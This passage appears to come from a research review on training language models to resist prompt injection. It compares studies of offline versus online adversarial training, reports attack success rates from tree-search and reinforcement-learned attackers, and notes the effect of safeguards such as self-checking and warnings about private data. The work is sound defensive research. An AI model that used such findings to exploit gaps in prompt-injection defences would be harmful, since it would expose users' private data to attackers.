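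The Gemini results fit the first half of this argument, since offline training stopped most old attacks but left the model vulnerable to new ones. The evidence that training on online attacks works better is weaker. In the closest comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time after joint training and 31.0% after training on fixed injections. But training on the fixed injections with GRPO instead gave 39.8%, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the source of the attacks. Each figure also comes from a single trained model. The biggest improvement came from demonstrations they collected outside the training loop, by attacking other models.

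Guo and colleagues generated attacks during training with a frozen attacker, and their model resisted human attackers much better. They then trained a new attacker by reinforcement learning against the finished model, and its success rate started low but gradually climbed. Training against the frozen attacker had evidently left weaknesses that the new one could learn to exploit. None of these studies uses the same attacker both offline and online, as Ivgi and Berant did with random word swaps.

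OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and both companies add other safeguards to the trained model. In Guo and colleagues' test, having the model check its own answers for violations lowered the human testers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% and slowed the new attacker's progress. On the calendar task, adding a warning about private data after the untrusted text cut the tree search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training.
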